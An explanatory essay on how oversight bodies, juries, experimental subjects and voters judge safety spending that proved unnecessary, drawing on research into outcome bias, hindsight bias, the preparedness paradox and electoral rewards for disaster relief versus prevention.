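# How oversight bodies and the public judge safety spending that proved unnecessary

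## What a quiet outcome shows about a precaution

Governments, companies and households often pay to prevent harms that then do not happen. A city raises its flood walls and the river stays low, or a health ministry buys vaccine for an epidemic that never comes. Afterwards, voters judge the spending at elections, legislators and auditors judge it in hearings and reports, and regulators judge it when they decide who pays. They all know that no harm came, which the people who spent the money could not have known.

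People can judge a decision *ex ante*, by what the decision maker knew or could have known at the time, or *ex post*, using knowledge of what happened afterwards. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same flood wall depending on which standard they use. Their choice of standard also affects decisions about the next flood wall, because officials notice what they get blamed for.

Psychologists have described two ways in which knowing the result distorts a judgement. One, outcome bias, is the habit of rating the quality of a decision by its result, even when the rater has all the information the decision maker had. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) shows why that condition matters by sorting information into what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the decision maker knew nothing that the judge doesn't, the result is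 the only extra information the judge has, and it has no bearing on whether the decision was a good one, but people in the paper's experiments still counted it.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once you know an outcome, how likely it looked beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) is the classic demonstration. Students read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and gave probabilities to four possible endings. On average, those who did not know the ending gave a British victory 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, Fischhoff reported 24 outcomes, some true and some false, to different groups. Every report raised the probability people gave to that outcome, by about 11 percentage points on average.

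Hindsight bias is probably a smaller effect than its fame suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.17. FORRT's replication register, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

In the preparedness paradox, a precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed, so the danger looks smaller than it was. This can happen even when nobody is biased. After New Year's Day in 2000 passed quietly, people could still argue about whether the world had needed to repair its computers, because the evidence was missing.

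### Four cases that look like two

Four cases are possible, depending on whether somebody took a precaution and whether the harm would have come if nobody had acted.

| | Harm would have come if nobody had acted | Harm would not have come anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody took a precaution** | Money spent, little or no harm | Money spent, no harm |
| **Nobody did** | Harm | No harm, nothing spent |

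Spending on a precaution that prevented a disaster looks the same from outside as spending on one that was never needed, although the first saved a great deal and the second saved nothing. A precaution that partly fails is easier to appreciate. When a flood spills over the top of a wall, everyone can see how much water the wall held back. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness* complained that early action therefore seems useful only when it "merely mitigates a disaster".

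A quiet outcome after a precaution has three possible explanations. The danger may never have been real, as when a suspected poison turns out to be harmless. It may have been real but not struck, just as most houses with bad wiring do not burn down in a given year. Or the precaution may have worked. The result alone does not show which explanation is right, so an investigator needs evidence from later science on the hazard, the record of similar hazards elsewhere, or the experience of people who faced the same danger without protection. The outcome counts against the original decision only if the danger was never real and the decision maker could have found that out in time.

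In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to count how often supposedly needless precautions turned out to have been needless. They collected 88 cases that other writers had cited as needless environmental and health regulation. A case qualified as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least high confidence that the activity did not pose that risk.

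About a third of the cases failed because the risk was real. For example, a federal research programme reported in 1996 that sulphur and nitrogen deposition had harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, although two books had dismissed acid rain as a threat to American forests. In another third, the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no regulator had acted on the alarm, the critics had looked at one risk and ignored others, or acting against one risk would have created another. That left four cases: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 against a blight that did not return.

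Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier publication of the same count for using criteria that let highly uncertain risks pass as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Cox argued that the method would therefore miss false positives even if there were many. This is a serious objection to the "real" third, but a lack of proof that a risk exists does not rule it out, so accepting the objection would move many of those cases into the unsettled group rather than the proven mistakes. Either way, the count cannot give a rate of false positives for regulation in general, because the 88 cases came from lists of alleged blunders.

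The four remaining cases also include two of the explanations above. Officials in 1976 believed that every new influenza strain had been followed by a major epidemic. They may have faced a real risk of an epidemic that then did not occur. Hansen and Tickner's definition depends on later evidence, so it puts such a risk in the same category as a sweetener that was safe all along.

### A good purchase that usually looks like waste

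Suppose a safeguard costs $10 and removes a 5% chance of losing $400. The expected loss without it is 0.05 × $400 = $20, so the safeguard is worth buying.

Together, 100 buyers in that position spend 1,000. Without the precaution, on average five of them would have lost 400 each, or 2,000 in all. All 100 have the same quiet year, so nobody can tell which five would have had a loss. An auditor who told each buyer "nothing would have happened to you" would be right about 95 of them, but would be wrong to conclude that the money was wasted, because the spending left the group 1,000 better off.

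The safeguard is worth its price whenever the chance of the loss is above 10/400, or 2.5%. For a possible loss of 4,000, the threshold is 0.25%. A buyer facing a 0.5% chance of losing 4,000 has the same expected loss of 20 and just as good a reason to pay, but would need the safeguard only once in 200 times. So when the possible harm is worse, a larger share of sound precautions will prove unnecessary.

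In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows an example from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false positives among possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than checking a healthy person. If every patient a hospital checked for a heart attack turned out to be having one, the hospital would be checking too few people.

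The same arithmetic would justify any precaution if someone claimed a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price concedes that it is a reasonable worry, but answers that a practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. In the example, the argument therefore depends on where the 5% came from. Quiet years would look the same whether the buyer took that figure from a careful study or made it up.

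The same figures also show how the two biases differ. After a quiet year, a judge with hindsight bias remembers the danger as 2% instead of 5%. The expected loss is then 8, so the buyer seems to have overpaid. A judge with outcome bias accepts the 5% and agrees that the expected loss of 20 exceeded the cost of 10, but still marks the buyer down because nothing happened. A dated memo recording the original estimate might correct the first judge, but it would not help the second, who already accepts that estimate.

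### How much a quiet year teaches

The example took the 5% chance of harm as given. Usually nobody knows the true chance, and watching what happens is one way to estimate it. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much the outcome should change that estimate.

Say a hazard has a yearly chance of causing harm of either 20% (the dangerous case) or 1% (the mild case), and that at first each looks equally likely. A year passes with no precaution and no harm. A quiet year had an 80% chance in the dangerous case and a 99% chance in the mild case, so the probability of the dangerous case becomes

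(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.447.

It has fallen from 50% to about 45%. The drop is small, but leaving the figure at 50% would mean ignoring evidence.

Now add a precaution that removes 90% of the risk. The yearly chance of harm drops to 2% in the dangerous case and 0.1% in the mild one, and a quiet year is nearly certain in both:

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.495.

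The probability of the dangerous case has fallen only from 50% to about 49.5%, so the year provided almost no evidence about whether the danger was real. If the precaution had removed all of the risk, the year would have provided none.

The difference becomes large over a longer run. Ten quiet years without the precaution lower the probability of the dangerous case to about 11%. Ten quiet years with it lower the probability only to about 45%, roughly the same as a single quiet year without it. A budget committee falls into the preparedness paradox if it treats the ten protected years as unprotected. Even if it makes no other mistake, it will put the probability of the dangerous case at 11% rather than 45%, and the yearly chance of harm without the precaution at about 3% rather than nearly 10%.

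The precaution makes bad years rare, but they are much more informative than quiet ones. One year with harm would raise the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 95%, with or without the precaution.

The same idea appears in evidence law. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, proposes that an outcome counts as evidence to the extent that one party's version of the facts was more likely to produce it than the other party's. Without the precaution, a quiet year has a probability of 80% in the dangerous case and 99% in the mild case, a modest difference. With the precaution, the probabilities are 98% and 99.9%, so a critic who cites the quiet year as proof of waste is citing an outcome that was almost equally likely whoever was right.

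### When results are fair evidence

The examples so far assumed that the judge knew everything the decision maker knew. In practice judges seldom do, so judging by results is sometimes reasonable.

Sanchirico (2003), a law professor, argues in *Finding Error* that courts can use outcomes as evidence of what a decision maker knew. When a product has injured someone, a juror may have to decide whether the manufacturer knew it was dangerous. The injury should raise the juror's estimate of how dangerous the product was, just as a win should raise anyone's estimate of how fast a horse is. Since the manufacturer designed the product, its beliefs probably tracked the real danger to some degree, so the injury is also evidence about what it knew. The argument requires that the decision maker was in a position to know more than the judge and is now unable or unwilling to tell all of it.

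Sanchirico proposes an experiment with urns that shows the size of the effect. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss selects one of them. An informed group sees one ball drawn in private and the experimenter puts it back. Onlookers know that the informed group saw a ball but not its colour, so they give even odds that it was red. Then everybody watches another draw, and this ball is red. The onlookers should now put 75% on the mostly red urn, which means that the chance that the informed group had also seen red is

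0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

The onlookers have no direct information about the private draw, but they are right to raise their estimate of the chance that it was red from 50% to 62.5%. If red stands for danger, they have good reason to suspect that the informed group had a warning. If the public ball had been black, the chance of a private red would have fallen to 37.5%.

Precautions often meet Sanchirico's conditions. For example, an agency requests money based on intelligence reports that legislators never see, and afterwards it has an incentive to make those reports sound alarming. If nothing happens, legislators can reasonably conclude that the reports were weaker than they had thought. This reason for considering the outcome doesn't apply if the agency discloses everything it had, or if it never knew more than anyone else.

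Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, goes further and argues that outcomes can be informative even to a judge who has all the original evidence, because the judge may be unsure what that evidence supports. Hedden imagines an analyst who has all the data on a chemical and a cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a statistical formula is correct. One version gives exposed people a 99.9% chance of the cancer, and the other gives them a 0.1% chance. After learning that an exposed person developed the cancer, the analyst should lean towards the first version. Hedden does not defend every use of hindsight, because people can shift their views further than the evidence warrants or shift them to protect their self-esteem.

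A reply to Hedden, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, points out that the psychologists often recognise these principles already. Baron and Hershey certainly did, since they told their subjects the probabilities so that the result would give no information about what the decision maker knew. Sanchirico doubts that this fully worked, because subjects could still imagine that a doctor knew more about the patient than was in the questionnaire. Sanchirico also warns that if people draw too little legitimate inference from results, the bias may be compensating, and removing it would make their judgements worse.

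Sanchirico's argument depends on the outcome revealing something about the real danger, and an effective precaution largely prevents that. In the earlier example, where the hazard was either 20% or 1%, suppose an official received a private report on which it was, and that the report, like the ball from the urn, had a three in four chance of being right. Ignoring what the official's own decision reveals, an outsider starts the year believing there is a 50% chance that the report was a warning. A quiet year lowers that to about 47% without the precaution, but only to 49.8% with it. An outsider who cannot see the report is therefore entitled to count the quiet year as evidence against the official, but it lowers the chance that there was a warning by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

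## How people judge precautions in experiments

To test for outcome bias, an experimenter can tell two groups of judges the same story about a decision and change only the ending.

### One operation, two endings

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments of this kind. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

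Each student rated both versions at separate points in a longer questionnaire, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Across the seven matched pairs of cases in that experiment, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, lower 9% and the same 46%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had not let the outcome count, although all four had done so.

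Another of the experiments makes it harder to believe that the students simply took a death as a sign of a careless doctor. Baron and Hershey asked 111 members of a class to imagine that a fellow student was choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, and that both of them would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the student tried the unknown deck, lost, and sensibly switched to the half-red deck. In another, the student tried the unknown deck, won, and switched even though the win was a reason to stay. The loser made the better decision, but among people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them again and one became less willing. Among those who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

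These were small groups of students. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the bypass case to 2,058 American adults, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

However, the two versions in this repetition differed in risk as well as outcome. The successful operation carried the original 8% risk of death, while the failed one carried only a 2% risk. Anyone judging by what the physician knew should have preferred the failed operation, because it was safer. The gap of 0.78 therefore probably understates the effect of the outcome, but we can't tell by how much. Both averages are positive, so although the death made people approve less, on average they still thought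 the physician had been right to operate.

### A precaution refused and then missed

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how people judge a precaution against flooding. Seventy-six Stanford students watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording in which actors argued about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city employed nobody to operate the bridge in winter, when the river usually froze and boats stopped running. A winter operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris jammed under it and threatened to cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage.

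American courts often decide whether someone was negligent with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would have prevented. In this experiment, the city should pay for the precaution if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. Every student heard this threshold in the recording and had to estimate the probability.

The witnesses disagreed about the risk. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though it had never risen as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector reported seeing no boat break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector claimed that boats had broken loose four or five times in his 40 years, but could not recall the occasions.

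Twenty-five students heard this evidence as a planning hearing, before the city had made its decision, and only six (24%) would have hired the operator. Another 26 heard the same evidence as a trial. They were told that the city had hired nobody, that a loose barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and that the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. Fifteen of them (58%) held the city liable for negligence, though most students in the planning hearing would not have hired the operator either.

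The other 25 students heard the trial with extra instructions meant to reduce hindsight bias. At the start, the judge told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had come and to think of the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter. Before they decided, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the other ways things could have gone. Fourteen of them (56%) still held the city liable.

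Kamin and Rachlinski offer two explanations for this failure. The students may have missed or ignored the instructions during a long trial, or they may have heard them but not done the thinking they asked for. In earlier studies where the method reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened or list facts in favour of other outcomes, whereas these students only had to think about the alternatives.

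With both trial groups combined, the difference between foresight and hindsight was 33 percentage points, but the groups were small, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 54. The students also may not have judged the probability before they judged the city. Those who wanted to hire the operator put the chance of a flood at 16% on average, and those who held the city liable put it at a similar 18%. Some may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number on the side of 10% that supported it. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame someone than a planning meeting does.

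Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that people underestimate harms that have not happened yet, which complicates the usual reading. If so, the students in the hearing made the mistake, and knowing about the flood corrected it. The experiment can't exclude this because nobody knows the true probability for an invented river. On the meteorologist's figures, the water was dangerously high in about 8% of years and had never reached the height of the new bridge, so deciding against the operator at least looks defensible.

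How much people blame a government for failing to prevent a terrorist attack may depend little on how likely they think the attack was. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) asked 111 Princeton students how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various attacks on famous buildings, bridges and stations. At the end of an hour of unrelated questionnaires, the students rated how likely the attacks were. They thought a truck bomb more likely than a hijacked aircraft (4.70 against 3.69 on a scale up to 10), but they would blame the government more for the aircraft (3.50 against 2.90 on a scale up to 6). For each type of attack, the correlation between students' likelihood and blame ratings was below 0.1.

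In another of their studies, 180 adults considered 12 attacks, ranging from a cyber attack to a nuclear explosion. Some saw a ranking of the attacks by likelihood, which they believed came from experts. Among people who set budget priorities, the correlation between priority and likelihood was 0.67 with the ranking and almost zero without it. Among people who assigned blame, the correlation between blame and likelihood was about zero with or without the ranking.

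Each group had only about 18 people, and when McGraw and colleagues analysed the answers person by person, the difference between budgets and blame fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also considered the alternative explanation that people blame the government most for attacks that would have been easy to stop. A separate group rated how easy each attack would be to prevent, and these ratings had no clear relation to blame. But the ratings barely differed between attacks, so this was a weak test.

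If the result holds, an agency can use probabilities to persuade people about a budget, but citing them after an attack will do little to protect the agency from criticism. People could accept the probabilities and still judge the agency more harshly, like the critic who accepts the original 5% estimate but marks the buyer down.

Both the flood and the terrorism studies asked about harm that nobody had prevented. Most experiments on precautions do the same, perhaps because lawsuits do too. A baker whose shop floods can sue a city that did not hire a drawbridge operator, but a taxpayer usually can't sue a city that hired one and then had a winter without a flood. None of the students in the drawbridge experiment heard about a city that hired an operator it turned out not to need.

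### Marked down for playing safe

Gambles are closer to the case of an unneeded precaution, because the experimenter can reveal what would have happened. In another of their experiments, Baron and Hershey asked 40 students to rate people who had chosen between a safer and a riskier option, on a scale from −30 to 30. The students could assume that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the chooser had no information they lacked.

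In one scenario, a man took $200 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won, although he received $200 in both versions.

The certain $200 works like a precaution, because the man gives up a likely extra $100 to avoid ending up with nothing. If the gamble would have won, he didn't need the protection. Across four pairs of this kind, learning that the safer choice had been unnecessary lowered the chooser's rating by about 5 points on the 60-point scale. Ratings of people who took the riskier option fell by about 10 points when they were unlucky.

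Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, found the same pattern using real money instead of questionnaire ratings. Their main experiment had 304 subjects, recruited from introductory economics courses, and lasted ten rounds. In each round one player, the agent, chose between a guaranteed sum and a lottery on behalf of another, the principal. One such choice was between $9 and a 25% chance of $30. Everybody then watched the roll of a four-sided die that settled the lottery, so the principal learned the result even if the agent had turned the lottery down. Finally, the principal could give away up to $15 of the experimenters' money, divided in any way between the agent and another agent picked at random.

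Agents who had chosen the certain sum received about $10.17 on average when the lottery would have lost and $8.32 when it would have won, even though their choice and the principal's earnings were the same in both cases and nobody could influence the die. After adjusting for the details of each lottery, Gurdal and colleagues estimated that these agents received $1.67 less when their caution proved unnecessary. For agents who had chosen the lottery, the adjusted difference between winning and losing was $4.42.

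When the principals gave their own agent less, they gave the other agent more, so they were not just in a bad mood about the money they had missed. They also considered how good the choice had been in advance, adding about 49 cents for each extra dollar of expected value. By that measure, the bad luck of having been needlessly careful cost an agent as much as making a choice with about $3.40 less expected value.

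Gurdal and colleagues then ran two more versions with 250 new subjects, in which giving money reduced the principals' own earnings. The penalty for unneeded caution remained in both, but it fell to $0.79 when each dollar given cost the principal a dollar and to $1.07 when it cost 33 cents.

Gurdal and colleagues think people do this because they are following a rule that makes sense in other situations. Suppose you hire an agent to choose investments and can't see how carefully the agent studies them. Paying by results gives the agent a reason to be careful. In the paper's mathematical model, the best contract pays the agent only when the chosen option turns out better than the rejected one. The agent goes unpaid after bad luck even if everyone knows they studied the options, because otherwise they would have had no reason to study them.

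None of this applied in the experiment. Agents could not have learned anything more about a fair die, and each pair met only once. The subjects seem to have brought the rule from ordinary life, where effort is usually hidden. If so, a legislature may be applying a reasonable rule where it doesn't fit when it cuts an agency's funds over a precaution that nobody could have known was unnecessary.

### When the precaution comes first and nothing follows

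Baron and Hershey also included a precaution that was a mistake from the start, although they designed it for another purpose. A woman has a 5% chance of having a certain cancer. She and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. If the X-ray came back positive, the probability of cancer would be

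(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.17.

This is still below 20%, so by their own rule no result could lead to treatment. The test has a cost and some danger, so the physician should not order it. In one version the physician orders it anyway, the result is negative, and the woman turns out to be healthy. The test was useless both in advance and in hindsight, but 41 students rated the decision 16.8 on average on the scale from −30 to 30, higher than for any other ending of the story. When the physician correctly skipped the test and the woman was healthy, the average was −1.0. In a repeat with 29 students, the two averages were 18.7 and −10.5.

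The students probably did not do the calculation. Ordering a test looks like what a careful doctor does, and a negative result for a healthy patient makes the test look accurate. A flood wall gives no similar sign that it works while the river stays low, and the students did not pay for the X-ray. Still, the case shows that people can warmly approve of a precaution that proved unnecessary, even when it was a bad idea.

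Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz (2021), in *If it works we didn't need it*, asked more directly when people call a costly measure an overreaction. They reported finding no earlier research on the question. American adults recruited online read two stories. In one, a town with a dam that might fail carries out an expensive construction project that displaces half its residents. In the other, a power company imposes rolling blackouts during the hottest weeks of the year to prevent wildfires. Participants rated each measure before and after learning the outcome, on a scale from 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction").

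In one experiment with 321 participants, some learned that a precaution had succeeded and others that the worst had happened anyway. The average rating was 56.9 after a success and 42.0 after a disaster, with higher ratings meaning more of an overreaction. These averages suggest that people see the same precaution as a slight overreaction when it succeeds and as inadequate when it fails.

Ratings from before the outcome averaged 58.4 when the story described the risk as high and 71.1 when it described the risk as low, or about 65 overall. People already thought the measures excessive at that point, so the success did not cause that view. It moved the average about 8 points closer to "appropriate", while a disaster moved it about 23 points in the same direction, past the midpoint.

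However, participants in that experiment read that the measure had succeeded. After a real precaution, people often know only that nothing happened. An earlier experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, with 320 participants, came closer to that situation. Some participants learned exactly how the measure had prevented the harm, while others learned of a good outcome without being told whether the measure had contributed to it. Those who got no explanation were more inclined to call the measure an overreaction. In a story about a dam, the explanation made a particularly large difference when the risk had been low.

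Kominsky and colleagues explain these judgements by what people imagine. Deciding whether a measure was excessive requires imagining what would have happened without it, and people tend to imagine events that are both likely and good. They seldom imagine the dam failing unless it does fail or someone prompts them to. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that displacing half of a town sounds like a lot.

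The researchers excluded everyone who failed questions about the stories. In the experiment with 321 participants, they excluded another 311 people, almost half of those who took part. The people who remained had paid more attention than a typical voter probably would. The stories also gave no exact probabilities or costs, so readers couldn't work out whether the measures were worth taking. We can compare the ratings with one another, but we can't say that a rating of 65 was too high.

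In a 2021 essay for the Social Science Research Council, the same researchers described a survey of 450 Americans. In January of that year, the worse people thought the pandemic had been, the less likely they were to call the Covid-19 measures an overreaction. People who thought the measures were an overreaction also reported following them less. The survey can't show whether the opinion or the behavior came first, and people who were already ignoring the measures had a good reason to decide they were excessive.

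There is also a little evidence of hindsight bias after a quiet period. McGraw and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Fischhoff and three co-authors about predictions of terrorism. After a year without incident, people remembered their own earlier estimates of the risk as lower than they had been, the same error as that of the judge who remembers a 5% danger as 2%.

### The four cases side by side

Three of these experiments have results for all four combinations of caution and luck. In the gambles, the certain sum stands for a precaution and a losing lottery stands for the harm.

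| | Baron and Hershey: $100 for certain, or a 50% chance of $200 (rating, −30 to 30) | Baron and Hershey: cancer test, 41 students (rating, −30 to 30) | Gurdal and colleagues: average payment to the agent, before adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precaution, and the danger was real** | 18.1 | 11.2 (the test missed the cancer) | $10.17 |
| **Precaution, and it was not needed** | 12.4 | 16.8 | $8.32 |
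| **No precaution, and harm came** | −8.9 | −9.3 | $4.22 |
| **No precaution, and no harm came** | 3.0 | −1.0 | $12.24 |

Outcome bias is the difference between how people rate a choice when it turns out well and how they rate the same choice when it turns out badly. We can't tell from the figures whether judges reward good luck or punish bad luck, because we don't know how they would have rated the choice without being told the outcome.

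Judges rate people who skip a precaution lowest when harm follows and much higher when it doesn't. In the money experiment, people who skipped the precaution and avoided harm earned more than anyone else. Judges rate people who take a precaution higher if they can see that it was needed, and somewhat lower if they can see that it wasn't. The cancer test is the exception, because the precaution failed when the danger was real.

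The penalty for an unneeded precaution was moderate, at about 5 points out of 60 in the ratings and $1.67 out of a possible $15 in the payments. In both experiments, luck mattered at least twice as much for people who had taken the gamble. In every column, the person who was needlessly careful did far better than the person who took no precaution and was unlucky.

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether people judge needless caution more favorably than a gamble that pays off. Students who rated the quality of a decision preferred the needlessly careful person, by 12.4 to 3.0 in the table, and their average ratings also favored caution for the other two certain sums that Baron and Hershey tried. The principals paid the lucky gambler more, $12.24 against $8.32, but they had just received the winnings, and nobody had asked them whether the decision was sound. An oversight body's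 response may therefore depend heavily on whether it has to give an opinion on a decision or only hand out money afterwards.

None of these experiments tested the simplest case, in which a precaution with a stated cost and probability is clearly worth buying in advance, no harm follows, and nobody can tell why. The gambles come close, but everyone in them sees how the wheel or die lands. A cautious agent whose lottery would have lost gets the extra $1.85 because the principal can see the loss that the agent avoided. Even when a flood wall works, the officials behind it often cannot show what loss it prevented, so they may be rewarded as if it had not been needed.

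## How voters respond to spending on prevention

Most American voters say in surveys that they want the government to spend more on preventing disasters, but they don't seem to reward politicians who do. Presidents have gained votes by sending money after a disaster but not by spending it beforehand. Political scientists disagree about whether the surveys or the election results show what voters want.

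### What presidents gained

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records from more than 3,000 American counties on the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control works, plans for hurricanes and training for firefighters. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

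Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections. Comparing different counties would mislead, because those that flood frequently also differ from the rest in income, politics and other ways. They allowed for the national swing in each election year, and adjusted for disaster damage and for the previous vote for the president's party in the county. They then tested whether a county that had received more money than usual over the past three years also voted for that party more than usual.

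They measured spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so an increase from $1 to $10 per person counts as much as one from $10 to about $60. For an increase from $1 to $10, their estimates imply these changes in the vote:

| Type of spending | Change in the vote for the president's party (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **All relief** | +0.77 | 0.33 to 1.22 |
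| **All preparedness** | −0.23 | −0.58 to 0.12 |
| **Relief paid directly to individuals** | +0.89 | 0.46 to 1.32 |
| **Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris** | −0.09 | −0.62 to 0.45 |
| **Preparedness for shared purposes, such as flood control** | −0.17 | −0.46 to 0.12 |

By this estimate, each extra vote took $27,000 of relief spending. Preparedness spending would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to vote share even at the top of its confidence interval, which is less than the smallest plausible gain from relief. Zero lies well inside that interval, so there is no clear sign that voters punish preparedness spending.

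The lower rows make the result harder to interpret. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for relief spent on clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded prevention paid to them directly. Voters may therefore have been responding to money they received, rather than caring about disasters only after they happen.

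Healy and Malhotra also found that counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point the president's party had won at the previous election. They adjusted for that earlier vote, but if officials also favoured counties where they expected the party to gain votes, the estimate of relief's effect on votes is too high. That bias would not explain why preparedness spending won no votes.

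Relief spending after a large disaster can raise the governing party's vote share by far more than one percentage point. Bechtel and Hainmueller estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote share by 7 percentage points in the affected areas that year. A quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and it was gone by 2009.

### How one dollar became fifteen

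Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the unrewarded spending was worth. They related the disaster damage in each county to its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, counting a cycle as the three years before an election. An increase of 1% in that spending went with a fall of 0.105% in damage during the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle nationally, so 1% more preparedness would have avoided

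0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million.

Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and avoided about $7.37 of damage per dollar within a single cycle.

Flood works last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added the benefits in later cycles. They assumed that the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere and that the works wear out at 6% a year. Over four years these rates compound to 17% and 26%, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about two thirds of the one before. The total is

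$7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

The figure is rough, since statistical error in the 0.105 alone means it could be anywhere from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average for past projects, and the next project would probably return less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. But even $3 of avoided damage for each $1 spent would be a good return.

That average covers both counties where a disaster struck and counties where none did. The country as a whole, like the 100 buyers of a $10 safeguard, can save much more than it spends even though many local projects never face a disaster.

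### What voters say they want

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short criticize Healy and Malhotra for inferring voters' preferences from how they voted. Gilens and his colleagues instead asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. Neither sample was random, though the researchers weighted both.

In the 2021 survey, 69% of respondents said the government should put prevention first, 20% chose relief, and 11% chose neither. They answered after being told how the two differ and that more spending might require a tax increase. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The gap was smaller when respondents considered each kind of spending separately, with 29% wanting "much more" spending on prevention and 22% wanting much more on relief.

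Gilens and colleagues worried that people might say they supported prevention only because it was the respectable answer. So before mentioning prevention, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. Later, after all respondents had read arguments for both sides, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for putting relief first.

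People also rated imaginary governors who were running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief. Others had refused to increase this spending because they wanted to avoid the tax rises and cuts. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. It raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

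By 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, people still put prevention first. But support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice as much as for relief.

To check against real votes, Gilens and colleagues looked for statewide ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. They found 12, and state legislatures had put 11 of them on a general election ballot. Voters approved nine of those 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general election ballots in a similar period. One more defeat would have brought the rate below 75%. Legislatures also tend to propose measures they expect to pass, sometimes soon after a disaster. Still, the results show that voters will often approve a specific and expensive precaution. In 2006, for example, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds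 for flood control, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

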